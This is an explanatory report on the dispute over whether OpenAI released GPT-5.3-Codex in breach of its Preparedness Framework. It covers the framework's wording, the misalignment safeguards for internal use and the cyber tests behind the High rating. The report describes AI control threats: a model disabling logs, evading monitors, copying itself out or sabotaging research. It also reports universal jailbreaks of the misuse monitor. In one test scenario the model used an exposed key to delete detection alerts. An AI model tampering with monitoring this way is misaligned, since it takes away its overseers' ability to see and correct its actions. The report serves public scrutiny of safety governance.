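# The complaint that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in breach of its Preparedness Framework

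## The release, the complaint and OpenAI's answer

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, an AI model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as having High capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's published policy for testing models for severe risks and deciding which safeguards they need. Within five days, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without some of the safeguards that the framework required. The group said this also broke SB 53, a California law that has required large AI developers to follow their own published safety policies since 1 January 2026. OpenAI denied both charges. The disputed safeguards mainly concern what the model itself might do while OpenAI's staff use it, rather than what customers might do with it.

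### The model

Unlike a chatbot, a coding agent can carry out a task by opening files, running commands and acting on the results, sometimes for hours. *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), OpenAI's release announcement, presented the model as a step beyond code, towards an agent that can do most of what a professional does on a computer. The model scored 64.7% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of office tasks on a visual desktop, compared with 38.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, and about 72% for people. By default, the agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment without network access, but users can loosen those limits.

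The announcement also called GPT-5.3-Codex OpenAI's "first model that was instrumental in creating itself". The Codex team had used early versions to debug the model's own training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results, and during the launch the model was still adjusting clusters of processors to surges in traffic. OpenAI presented this work as evidence of productivity. It also shows that OpenAI was using the model internally before its public release, which matters because the disputed safeguards apply to large-scale internal use. In its published defence, OpenAI does not rely on the claim that its internal use was too small for the safeguards to apply.

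### How the Preparedness Framework works

Version 2 of the framework, dated 15 April 2025, was in force when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post that introduced this version, describes a process for tracking and preparing for capabilities that could bring new risks of severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

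OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of its three tracked categories: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High when it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route. In cybersecurity, that means removing the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model reaches Critical when it creates a route to severe harm that has no ready precedent, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. OpenAI may not deploy a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk. For a Critical model, the safeguards must also be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

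Research categories are areas that OpenAI studies without binding thresholds, because it considers the threat poorly understood or hard to measure. One is sandbagging, in which a model performs differently on safety tests than it would in real use. Another is long-range autonomy, a model's ability to pursue a goal through long sequences of actions without human direction. Long-range autonomy was part of a tracked category, Model Autonomy, in the framework's first version, but OpenAI made it a research category in 2025, saying that the threat model for it was not yet mature. OpenAI's argument in February 2026 that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy therefore relied on a capability for which its own policy set no threshold.

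Before a deployment, OpenAI runs automated tests on the model and compiles the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company, reads the report and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, staff write a Safeguards Report describing the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against it, how well they work and how much risk remains. The group then recommends deployment, more testing or stronger safeguards. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, and can do so without the group's advice. The same person also appoints the group's members. A committee of the board oversees these decisions and the board can reverse them, but no outside body has to approve a release.

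Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High for biology and chemistry, below High for self-improvement, and High for cybersecurity as a precaution. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, says OpenAI had no definitive evidence of High cyber capability but could not rule it out.

### Misuse and misalignment, outside and inside the company

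The framework distinguishes between a malicious user, who turns a model to harmful ends, and a misaligned model, which causes harm on its own. Misuse safeguards are for the first case. If someone asks Codex to write software that steals passwords, training can make the model refuse, or a monitor can catch the request. Misalignment safeguards are for cases such as an agent that, while repairing code for a research team, tries to switch off the logs that would show its supervisors what it had done. A second system could review the agent's actions and block that one, or restricted permissions could put the logs out of its reach. Fortune (2026) returned to the subject in July and described these protections as a way to catch a model that acts deceptively, hides its true capabilities or otherwise works against its developers' intentions.

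Deployment can also be external, as when a subscriber has Codex fix a bug in a shop's website, or internal, as when OpenAI's research team used Codex to monitor and debug the training run for this release. This distinction is separate from the one between misuse and misalignment, but the two tend to correspond. Misuse is mainly a worry once people outside the company have access. Misalignment is a particular worry inside the company, because an agent there may work close to the code, training runs and monitoring on which other safety measures depend, and skill at hacking would help it get past restrictions.

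Of the three High thresholds, only the cybersecurity one requires misalignment safeguards, and only for large-scale internal deployment. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary on version 2, notes the same thing. Earlier models had reached High in biology, so the question of these safeguards first arose with GPT-5.3-Codex.

To prevent misuse, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, ran a two-stage monitor over conversations, tracked suspicious accounts and set up Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that checks the identity of people who do a lot of sensitive security work. Testers spent 3,526 hours attacking the monitor and found six complete "universal jailbreaks", techniques that defeated it on every one of a set of forbidden requests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, built another in about ten hours. OpenAI concluded that the testers'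 six were no reason to hold back the release, and the Safety Advisory Group, working from an internal Safeguards Report, found the cyber safeguards sufficient. That judgement is open to doubt, but OpenAI did follow the process. The system card contains no comparable finding for misalignment during internal deployment, and the complaint is about that omission.

### From 5 to 10 February 2026

On Thursday 5 February OpenAI opened GPT-5.3-Codex to paying ChatGPT customers through its Codex tools. It held back API access, which lets outside developers build the model into their own software and run it at scale. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, reported that the controls were unusually tight for a product launch, and quoted a post on X in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the model "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity on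 our preparedness framework". In the same post, Altman announced the trusted-access pilot and $10 million in credits for defensive security work.

The system card came out the same day. In a short note near its end, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the internal safeguards only for models that combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy. OpenAI had therefore published the core of its answer before the Midas Project's accusation reached the press, so it did not invent its reading under pressure from a reporter. But it had also noticed the problem before the launch and chose to explain the rule in the release documents rather than change it.

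On 9 February Altman announced that the model was also rolling out in Cursor, GitHub and VS Code, which are widely used programming products. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes the announcement in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), an article in Fortune, brought the accusation to a wide audience on Tuesday 10 February. The Midas Project mainly argued that the High rating required misalignment safeguards, which OpenAI did not appear to have put in place before deployment. Even if OpenAI's reading of the rules prevailed, the group said, OpenAI could not prove that the model lacked the relevant autonomy, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The group also argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified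 them before the release.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that the company was confident it complied with SB 53 and other laws on frontier AI safety. The spokesperson said the model had gone through the full testing and governance process and had not shown long-range autonomy. OpenAI based the claim about autonomy on proxy evaluations, which test something related to a capability when no direct test exists, and on the judgement of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the same documents and wrote on X that the criterion "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

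The California Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws on AI transparency and safety. It said it could not comment on investigations, even to confirm or deny that one existed, so its response is not evidence either way. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026, but over later cybersecurity incidents (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

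Fortune revised its article the same day. The editors moved OpenAI's denial higher, changed the headline to make clear that the company disputed the allegation, and explained that OpenAI had meant the note in the system card to clarify ambiguous language. They did not retract any of the Midas Project's claims.

### Who complained, and in what form

The Midas Project is a nonprofit founded by Tyler Johnston. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the group calls itself a watchdog and wants AI to benefit everyone, not only the companies that build it. The group was already checking whether companies kept their own promises before this complaint. In a February 2025 press release, it announced a report on the commitments that sixteen AI companies had made at a summit in Seoul the year before, and concluded that companies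 had fallen short (Midas Project, 2025). It also runs Watchtower, an online dashboard that records changes to corporate AI safety policies and apparent violations of them.

The group made its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex in a public analysis. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an essay Gallagher wrote on the group's behalf, summarises the case and directs readers to the full version on Watchtower. Mowshowitz also says that the group "wrote up" the issue, and adds that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, investigated further and found the company's explanations unconvincing. None of these accounts, nor Fortune's, mentions a letter to the Attorney General or a filing with a court or agency, and no such document has surfaced. "Complaint" therefore has its everyday meaning here. There is no case number, sworn evidence or formal reply from OpenAI,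 so the company's position has to be pieced together from the system card and its statements to the press.

### Three questions

The dispute comes down to what the framework required, what the model could do, and what the law makes of the answer.

If the framework required misalignment safeguards for any High cyber model in large-scale internal use, the requirement applied regardless of the model's autonomy. In that case, OpenAI had to have the safeguards in place from the moment it treated the model as High, and its later account of what it had meant could at most excuse a failure to do so.

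If OpenAI's reading is right, whether it breached the framework depends on how capable GPT-5.3-Codex was of working unsupervised for long periods, and on what OpenAI should assume when it can't tell. OpenAI could not rule out that the model had High capability in cybersecurity, so it treated the model as High. Mowshowitz argues that it should apply the same rule to autonomy, for which it admits it has no robust test. OpenAI instead decided that it did not need to apply the safeguards because the evidence of autonomy was weak.

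SB 53 gives a company's own policy legal force. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Johnston told Fortune in September, summarising the law for Forlini; once a company has set its rules, it has to follow them. The law also prohibits misleading statements about compliance. A court would have to decide how freely a developer may interpret a rule it wrote, and whether a note published on the day of release can settle what the rule meant.

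## What the framework's wording required

The dispute over the text is about one line of a table in version 2 of the framework. The table's four columns give each tracked category, its capability threshold, the associated risk of severe harm, and "risk-specific safeguard guidelines". In the row for High cybersecurity capability, the last column has four bullet points. OpenAI and its critics disagree about the third, and about whether a phrase in the risk column limits it.

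### The four requirements for a High cyber model

The first bullet reads "Require security controls meeting High standard". These controls protect the model itself, above all against theft of its weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. An appendix lists the practices, including layered defences, multi-factor authentication, strict limits on which employees can reach the model, staff on call around the clock and regular outside audits. OpenAI requires the same controls for models rated High in its other two tracked categories.

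The second bullet, "Require safeguards against misuse meeting High standard", applies to external deployment. OpenAI must address every plausible known way a malicious user could cause severe harm. For each one, it can argue that users cannot get the dangerous help from the model, that monitors will catch them before the harm grows too large, or that the people with access will not use the model to cause that harm. GPT-5.3-Codex's refusal training, conversation monitor and identity checks closely match these arguments.

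The disputed third bullet reads "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", followed by "for large-scale internal deployment". That is the bullet's only condition, and OpenAI does not say how much internal use counts as large-scale. According to another appendix, C.2, the safeguards should "sufficiently minimize the risk" that a misaligned model gets around human control and carries out severe harm.

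The fourth bullet commits OpenAI to "contribute towards improved cyberdefense policies and tools for cyberdefense". It sets no standard, so OpenAI could hardly breach it. In the system card, OpenAI cited free access to Aardvark, its security research agent, for some open-source projects, and joint work on threat models through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

The card also has a short passage on security controls and a long one on misuse. It describes work in progress on misalignment during internal deployment, then explains why the framework did not yet require the safeguards.

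The third bullet concerns internal deployment, so the public launch on 5 February did not itself trigger it. The bullet would apply even to a model that OpenAI used heavily internally and never sold. On the critics' reading, the obligation began when OpenAI first used a High model at scale internally, possibly before the launch. The launch matters because OpenAI disclosed and explained the rating that day.

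### Where the framework mentions autonomy

The words "in conjunction with" appear in the High cybersecurity row, in the column on risk but not the column on safeguards. The first paragraph of the risk cell is about people. If a model removes the bottlenecks that hold attackers back, the volume of existing kinds of cyberattack could rise and upset the balance between offence and defence. The second paragraph is about the model itself. "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", OpenAI wrote, models that could bypass its sandboxes or monitoring "could compromise OpenAI's ability to track and mitigate all other risks".

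By comparison, the row for AI self-improvement requires only security controls for a model that reaches High. A model reaches that level when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Such a model would presumably work close to OpenAI's research code, yet the row contains no misalignment safeguards and does not mention autonomy.

Long-range autonomy is listed in a second table, for research categories. OpenAI defines it as the ability to carry out a sequence of actions long enough to realise a High-level threat, such as a cyberattack, "without being directed by a human". This includes the ability to trick people where the threat requires it. Beside the definition, under "Potential response", OpenAI wrote that it would require a "misalignment" safeguards report if a model has High or Critical capability in any tracked category. As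 the research category matured, OpenAI would also decide how autonomy should affect governance, including safeguards for internal and external deployment.

Autonomy comes up again in Appendix C.2, which lists five claims a developer can use to show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm. The first is "Lack of Autonomous Capability". The others are that the model has good values, that it reliably follows instructions that rule out harm, that human and automated oversight would catch and stop it, and that the system around it denies it the access it would need to cause such harm. OpenAI has to cover every plausible known route to severe harm with at least one of these claims.

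### OpenAI's note and the two readings

In its system card note, OpenAI wrote that the framework's wording "could give the impression" that it required safeguards for any internal deployment of a High cyber model, "regardless of long range autonomy capabilities of a model". The company said it intended the requirement to cover only High cyber models that were also autonomous over long periods. It put the words "in conjunction with" in quotation marks, and promised to make the intended meaning more explicit in future versions of the framework.

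The quoted phrase comes from the description of the risk, and the note turns it into a condition on the safeguard.

The two readings give the same result for most models. The table covers only what the cybersecurity row requires, on the assumption that OpenAI is using the model internally on a large scale.

| | Model has long-range autonomy | Model lacks long-range autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| **High in cybersecurity** | Both readings: misalignment safeguards required | **The readings part here.** Critics: safeguards required. OpenAI: safeguards not required |
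| **Below High in cybersecurity** | Both readings: not required | Both readings: not required |

The bottom left cell needs a qualification, because under the research-category entry an autonomous model that was High only in biology might still need a misalignment report. GPT-5.3-Codex was also High in biology, so if it had long-range autonomy, that entry suggested it needed a report regardless of its cyber rating.

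OpenAI puts GPT-5.3-Codex in the top right cell, among models without long-range autonomy. If the model belonged in the top left, OpenAI needed the safeguards even under its own reading of the framework, and the dispute over wording would make no difference. The wording matters only if the model lacked long-range autonomy, or if OpenAI was entitled to proceed as though it did.

OpenAI could also have argued that a precautionary rating triggers no requirements, but it has not. The system card contradicts that argument. Its introduction describes the rating as "activating the associated safeguards", and a later passage calls those safeguards "a necessary precaution".

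Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, contrasts the introduction's promise with the admission near the end that existing measures fell short. The contrast is fair, although the introduction then describes only defences against "threat actors", so OpenAI did not say there that it had put misalignment safeguards in place. Someone who read only the introduction could still easily have believed that all four requirements were in force.

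### The plain wording

On its own, the third bullet favours the critics. Where the framework limits a safeguard, it does so in the bullet itself. Misuse safeguards are for external deployment, and misalignment safeguards are for large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI had autonomy in mind, since the adjacent column mentions it, but did not list it as a limit.

Nathan Calvin of Encode bases his argument on this wording. In the post that Nolan quotes, he accused OpenAI of calling the criteria ambiguous when it should have admitted that it "didn't follow their plan or update it before the release". Gallagher agrees, writing that the High classification "should have triggered misalignment safeguards", and reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler also found the language unambiguous.

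All of these judgements date from after the dispute began, but Mowshowitz had already read the rule this way in spring 2025. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, his review of the new version, he wrote that for cybersecurity a developer needs the misuse measures and "also you need the C.2 requirements against misalignment". He mentioned no condition about autonomy. He did write that "something's not right" with Appendix C.2, because it opens by saying that several categories pose this kind of risk when only one of them triggers the safeguards.

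OpenAI's best reply rests on the table's layout. The last column is headed "risk-specific", so each safeguard should address a risk in the column beside it. The High cyber row describes two risks, and its bullets include two kinds of deployment safeguard. Misuse safeguards address the first risk, that attackers could work at greater scale. Misalignment safeguards address the second, that a model could evade OpenAI's controls. OpenAI described this second risk as arising together with long-range autonomy. On this view, a model without that autonomy does not pose the second risk, so it does not need misalignment safeguards.

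This is a reasonable reading of the table, and at least one outsider had thought of it long before the dispute. Within a day of the framework's publication, the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* said that misalignment safeguards were "probably" among the requirements for a High cyber model. It added in a footnote that they might apply only if the model also had long-range autonomy, and that "it's not clear". Another footnote said that readers had to do "some exegesis" and that "the result is confusing".

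The commentary is the best independent evidence for OpenAI's claim that the wording was ambiguous, because its author had no wish to help the company and called it "very untrustworthy on AI safety" in the same piece. Calvin, Mowshowitz and Adler therefore go too far if they mean that no careful reader could have been in doubt. Still, one reading of an ambiguous text can be better than the other, and the commentary's "probably" favoured the reading that the critics now defend.

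The word "guidelines" in the column's heading supports OpenAI's case a little more, since guidelines are usually flexible. But the first three bullets all begin with "Require", and OpenAI said in its announcement of version 2 that the High and Critical thresholds "map to specific operational commitments".

### Autonomy inside the Safeguards Report

Appendix C.2 is harder for OpenAI to explain. If OpenAI's reading is right, a developer needs misalignment safeguards for a High cyber model only when the model has long-range autonomy, so the developer would turn to the appendix only after finding that its model was autonomous. But the first claim listed in the appendix is that the model is "not capable of carrying out tasks autonomously", which that developer could not truthfully say.

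The appendix almost certainly means the same capability. In it, OpenAI writes that the claim would be supported by long-range autonomy evaluations showing that the model "cannot act autonomously as described in the threat model", and refers back to the section that defines long-range autonomy. OpenAI wrote "Not applicable" in the safeguards column because the claim is about what the model can do and needs no extra protection. The framework therefore already treats the argument that OpenAI made in February as part of the case for the model's safety.

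OpenAI's reading can be defended in several ways. The appendix covers High capability in any tracked category, so the drafters may have included the claim for completeness. The appendix also describes its contents as illustrative. Or OpenAI may have meant that a suspicion of autonomy triggers the report, which then tests the suspicion. This last defense is coherent but doesn't match the note, which makes the safeguards depend on autonomy itself. In the same passage, OpenAI concedes that it has no robust way to test for autonomy.

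*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* instead took the claim about autonomy, together with the research-category entry, as a hint that long-range autonomy might be what triggers the misalignment work. But the entry fits better with the critics' reading, that the cybersecurity row applies regardless of autonomy. On that reading, the entry extends the misalignment report to autonomous models that are High in biology or self-improvement. If the row already depends on autonomy, the entry largely duplicates it for cyber models, though not completely, because the entry is only a "potential" response and mentions a report, while the row requires safeguards outright.

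The second claim in the appendix gives another reason to keep the question of autonomy inside the report. Under that claim, a developer can argue that its model has good values and shows few signs of deception or scheming. Nobody suggests that a developer may skip the safeguards case because it believes its model is well behaved, since that argument is part of the case. An argument that the model lacks autonomy has the same status in the appendix. OpenAI can correctly answer that the risk column names autonomy and not bad values, but its position then again depends on that one sentence.

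For a Safeguards Report, OpenAI has to match each plausible route to severe harm with a safeguard, a way to measure its effectiveness and a level of effectiveness it must reach. For GPT-5.3-Codex, one route might be an agent with access to research code using its hacking skill to disable the logs. Staff could argue that the model cannot sustain such a plan without human direction, and cite autonomy tests. They could argue that monitors would stop it, and cite exercises in which testers pose as a rogue agent and try to evade them. They could also rely on restricted permissions, after checking whether the model can break through deliberately weakened versions of the same controls.

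The report must also state any notable limits of the evidence, and the Safety Advisory Group reviews the whole case. If lack of autonomy is instead a reason not to write the report, OpenAI can reach the same conclusion without setting out any of this. The spokesperson whom Nolan quoted said the group did agree that the model had not shown long-range autonomy. That is a judgement about what the model can do, which is narrower than a finding that the safeguards around its internal use were good enough.

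### What the safeguards were for

OpenAI has a stronger argument from the purpose of the misalignment safeguards, which is to stop a model from breaking out of the company's controls. A model that is good at hacking but loses track of its goal after a few steps, or needs a person to tell it what to do next, is unlikely to break out. OpenAI wrote in the system card that a model with a tendency to copy itself out of the company's systems or sabotage research could plausibly succeed if it also had High cyber skill and capabilities such as long-range autonomy. The company said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had either the tendency or the autonomy, and that it had identified misuse, through threat modelling, as the most important immediate risk at this level of capability.

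The same passage also gives the critics some support. OpenAI wrote there that as models reach High cyber capability, internal deployment becomes "a meaningful surface to consider", because hacking skill "can remove a key bottleneck" to such harm. This explains why drafters might attach the safeguards to cyber capability alone. It was the one ingredient that OpenAI had a threshold for and believed it could measure.

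A safeguard needs an observable trigger. OpenAI places a capability in its tracked categories only if it can build tests that closely follow the potential for harm. On OpenAI's reading, the framework made a binding safeguard depend on autonomy, a capability it had left in the research categories. That reading may be correct, but it would make the safeguard hardest to trigger when OpenAI knew least about autonomy.

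The row's second risk, that a model could compromise OpenAI's ability to track "all other risks", is another reason for an early trigger. If a model can tamper with monitoring, the company may not be able to trust the evidence it would use to judge whether the model had become dangerous. A developer worried about this would want protections in place before it was sure it needed them. But this purpose cannot settle the reading by itself, because it would also be a reason to require misalignment safeguards for a High self-improvement model, and the text plainly does not require them there.

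### The time OpenAI had to clarify

OpenAI said it had "recently realized" that the wording was ambiguous. The published commentary had pointed out the same uncertainty almost ten months earlier, though nothing shows whether anyone at OpenAI read it. The company's own forecasts gave it a stronger reason to check. In November 2025, it said in the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* system card that the model did not reach High in cybersecurity but that it expected models "to cross the High cybersecurity threshold in the near future".

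Under Version 2 of the framework, OpenAI commits to start work on the matching safeguards if a system appears likely to cross a threshold, even before a formal finding. To do that for cybersecurity, someone would have had to read the four bullets and ask what each one required. By the time the first High cyber model came out, OpenAI had had at least two months to notice that the third bullet was unclear.

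OpenAI could also have changed the framework's wording. The Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed amendment and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. The framework does not require outside approval or a notice period. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project made a similar point when he told Nolan that a company could keep "changing it as needed, but not violating or lying about it". In OpenAI's favour, the framework calls for a review only once a year, so none was overdue in February.

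The timing is more relevant to OpenAI's diligence than to the meaning of the words, since a company can be slow to clarify a rule and still be right about what it meant. It does weaken the suggestion that the problem surprised OpenAI, and it means OpenAI could have cleared up an honest misunderstanding before anyone had to decide whether to deploy.

### Settling an ambiguity on release day

The people who write a policy usually know what they meant, so their account deserves some weight. OpenAI also disclosed its reading in a note at release, and without it outsiders would have had much less to complain about. The framework also leaves the company room for judgement. Capability findings rest on "holistic judgment", the lists of safeguards are illustrative, and OpenAI described the framework at its launch as a "living document" that it expected to keep updating.

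The framework's text sets some limits on that latitude. The Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, but there is no matching rule for when it is unclear what a safeguard requires. The framework sets out one procedure for lowering safeguards, which applies when another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. To use it, OpenAI must confirm the facts, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and stay more protective than the other developer. OpenAI did not invoke that procedure for GPT-5.3-Codex.

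The note did not amend the framework either. OpenAI said it would make its intended meaning more explicit in "future versions", which implies that the current version remained in force as written. The note can therefore help only as evidence of what the April 2025 text already meant, and it is weak evidence. OpenAI wrote it when the stricter reading would have required safeguards that it had not finished building, and it produced no earlier draft, guidance or minutes showing that its staff had understood the rule this way. The sentence in the risk column, which predates the dispute, is better evidence for OpenAI than anything in the note.

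Gallagher classifies several AI companies' failures to keep their safety promises as evading, ignoring or changing the rules, and puts OpenAI under evading. She also points out that no independent body can resolve such a dispute before a model is released. OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and decided whether it had complied. "Evading" implies a motive that the documents do not establish. But if a company's later account of its intentions could always override its published words, outsiders could not check whether it had kept its promise.

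On the text alone, the critics' reading is better. The bullet has no autonomy condition, and the appendix treats lack of autonomy as one of the arguments a developer can make when presenting its safeguards. OpenAI's reading has some support in the risk column, so it is better described as a mistaken interpretation than as an invention.

### A breach of procedure or of substance

Even on the critics' reading, the framework did not necessarily require OpenAI to build anything new. It lets a developer address a route to harm with a single well-supported claim, and one of the claims it allows is that the model lacks autonomy. OpenAI could have written a report on internal deployment, argued that GPT-5.3-Codex could not sustain an attack without human direction, and asked the Safety Advisory Group to accept the argument. If the evidence was good enough, OpenAI's failure was procedural, because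 it reached a defensible conclusion without following the steps in its policy.

If the evidence was not good enough, OpenAI also failed in substance, because it was using the model without safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it monitored internal use only after the fact, and that this monitoring did not prevent harm in a way that "would be adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks". The monitoring was therefore not a sufficient safeguard on its own. The statement also suggests that OpenAI saw such a report as separate from the internal report on cyber safeguards that the card summarises. The card describes sandboxes for customers who use Codex, but does not say what restrictions applied to OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI otherwise relied on its claim about autonomy, which rested on proxy evaluations, and on some reassurance from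 monitoring that the model had a low propensity for misalignment.

A substantive breach is difficult to prove because the standard is vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complained in 2025 that the safeguards sections do not say how much assurance is enough, and that an unspecified subset of the misalignment claims would suffice. OpenAI could have filed a fairly thin report and still argued that it met the High standard. The procedural charge is easier to judge because it depends on whether a document and a finding exist.

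The complaint also raises a substantive issue, because much of what the framework requires for a High model is written argument and review. OpenAI promises to publish information about its safeguards for any model beyond a High threshold. For a misalignment report, staff would have had to write down how much risk remained when OpenAI used GPT-5.3-Codex on its own systems, and how far they trusted their proxy evaluations. The Safety Advisory Group would then have had to say whether it was confident in the result.

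## The tests behind the High cybersecurity rating

The critics read the framework as requiring the misalignment safeguards because OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI chose that rating after the model passed three tests of hacking skill, but it did not conclude that the model had reached the High threshold.

### What High means and how OpenAI tests for it

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches High if it could remove the bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, either by automating a whole operation against fairly well-defended targets or by automatically finding and exploiting flaws that are "operationally relevant", meaning that they matter in real attacks. In a post on cyber resilience written before the release, OpenAI described the level more concretely, as the ability to build working remote attacks on well-defended systems using previously unknown flaws, or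 to "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. The second criterion in the post is looser than the framework because a model could meet it by assisting with an attack without automating one.

Nobody can test directly for High cybersecurity capability without attacking real, defended organisations. OpenAI instead studied past cyber incidents that had caused severe harm, and found that each had required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid detection. It then chose a benchmark for each skill. OpenAI first used these three benchmarks in November 2025, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

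### Capture-the-flag challenges

In a capture-the-flag challenge, a contestant breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program or system to retrieve a hidden string of text, the flag. OpenAI collected publicly available challenges in areas such as web applications, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). It kept only those that its in-house expert judged to need professional-level skill, and each solution had to combine at least two exploitation steps.

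The model worked on a Linux computer with common hacking tools installed. OpenAI ran each challenge 16 times and reported pass@12, which counts a challenge as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. This measures peak performance rather than reliability. GPT-5.3-Codex matched GPT-5.2-Codex, and OpenAI saw no material change in peak performance.

The challenges follow scripted paths and test skills in isolation. They leave out most of what makes a real campaign hard, including deceiving people, adapting to defenders and making sense of messy data.

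### CVE-Bench

CVE-Bench is a public benchmark of real vulnerabilities in web applications. The model attacks a copy of each application in an isolated environment. OpenAI chose the harder setting, in which the model gets a general description of its task but no description of the flaw, and also withheld the applications' source code. OpenAI could not run six of the 40 challenges because of technical problems.

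OpenAI uses this benchmark to measure consistency, so it reports the success rate of a single attempt, averaged over three runs. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87%. With 34 challenges and three runs of each, that gap is about three attempts out of 102.

The gap is small, but the two scores fall on either side of OpenAI's pass mark. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) judged the older model's result strong but short of the threshold, on the grounds that even an occasional pattern of mistakes was incompatible with attacks at scale. The text of the system cards does not state the pass mark. If OpenAI left it unchanged between December and February, it was above 87% and no higher than 90%.

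The benchmark also covers only web applications, but flaws in operating systems tend to matter more in serious attacks. OpenAI's security experts considered the vulnerabilities in the benchmark relatively straightforward.

### Cyber Range

The Cyber Range comes closest to the framework's definition. It is OpenAI's own set of simulated networks, in which the model receives an attacker's objective and must make a plan, find weaknesses and link several of them to reach it. OpenAI runs each scenario 16 times and, as with the capture-the-flag challenges, counts it as passed if the model succeeds at least once.

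GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of the 15 scenarios (80%), compared with eight (53%) for GPT-5.2-Codex. In December, when the set had 11 scenarios, OpenAI reported 72.7% for GPT-5.2-Codex. That model's score fell because OpenAI then added four scenarios and it failed them all. GPT-5.3-Codex did better on both the original scenarios, passing ten of 11, and the new ones, passing two of four. However, each scenario is worth almost seven percentage points, and newer models don't always score higher. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the model from November, passed nine, one more than GPT-5.2-Codex.

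The model failed three scenarios: one that required it to evade detection, one that involved an attack on network infrastructure, and one that involved stolen credentials. GPT-5.2-Codex had solved the stolen-credentials scenario by a route that OpenAI had not intended and later closed.

OpenAI thought some of the passes mattered more than the total. In one scenario, earlier models had succeeded only when testers gave them key technical details, but GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded without them. OpenAI also took the runs as a sign of better long-horizon autonomy, which is relevant to its later defence.

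In the detection scenario, the simulated defences detected the model and blocked it from finishing. The model then found a key that OpenAI's test system had exposed by mistake, used it to delete the alerts and completed the task. After OpenAI fixed the mistake, the model kept trying similar things and failed. The episode is evidence that the model is skilled at tampering with monitoring, which the disputed misalignment safeguards are meant to contain. It is not evidence that the model would act against its developers, because it had been instructed to play an attacker.

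OpenAI lists two main weaknesses in the Cyber Range. The simulated networks mostly lack the active defences of a hardened target. They also contain less clutter than a network that people have used for years, which makes the best line of attack easier to find.

### What an outside evaluator found

Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, ran its own challenges on a near-final version of GPT-5.3-Codex. It gave the model up to 1,000 steps per challenge and access to web search. The table shows average success rates for the new model and earlier ones Irregular tested.

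| Model and date of report | Network attacks | Finding and exploiting flaws | Evading detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | 37% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, December 2025 | 79% | 80% | 49% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, repeated for February 2026 | 68% | 75% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, repeated for February 2026 | 100% | 80% | 53% |
| **GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026** | **86%** | **72%** | **53%** |

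Irregular's *Model Evaluation* calls GPT-5.3-Codex "materially similar" to the two GPT-5.2 models. The comparison is rough because Irregular ran the new model in OpenAI's Codex software and the older ones in its own, and the two sets of results for GPT-5.2-Codex differ by as much as 11 points. The figures for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max may be too low, because Irregular had little time to experiment with the feature that lets the model keep working after its memory fills up.

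Even so, the largest improvement in Irregular's results came between November and December, when OpenAI was still rating its models below High. OpenAI changed the rating in February, when a model first passed all of OpenAI's own tests, but Irregular's results showed no comparable jump then. OpenAI may have rated the new model High before it reached that level, or GPT-5.2-Codex may have been closer to High than OpenAI had judged.

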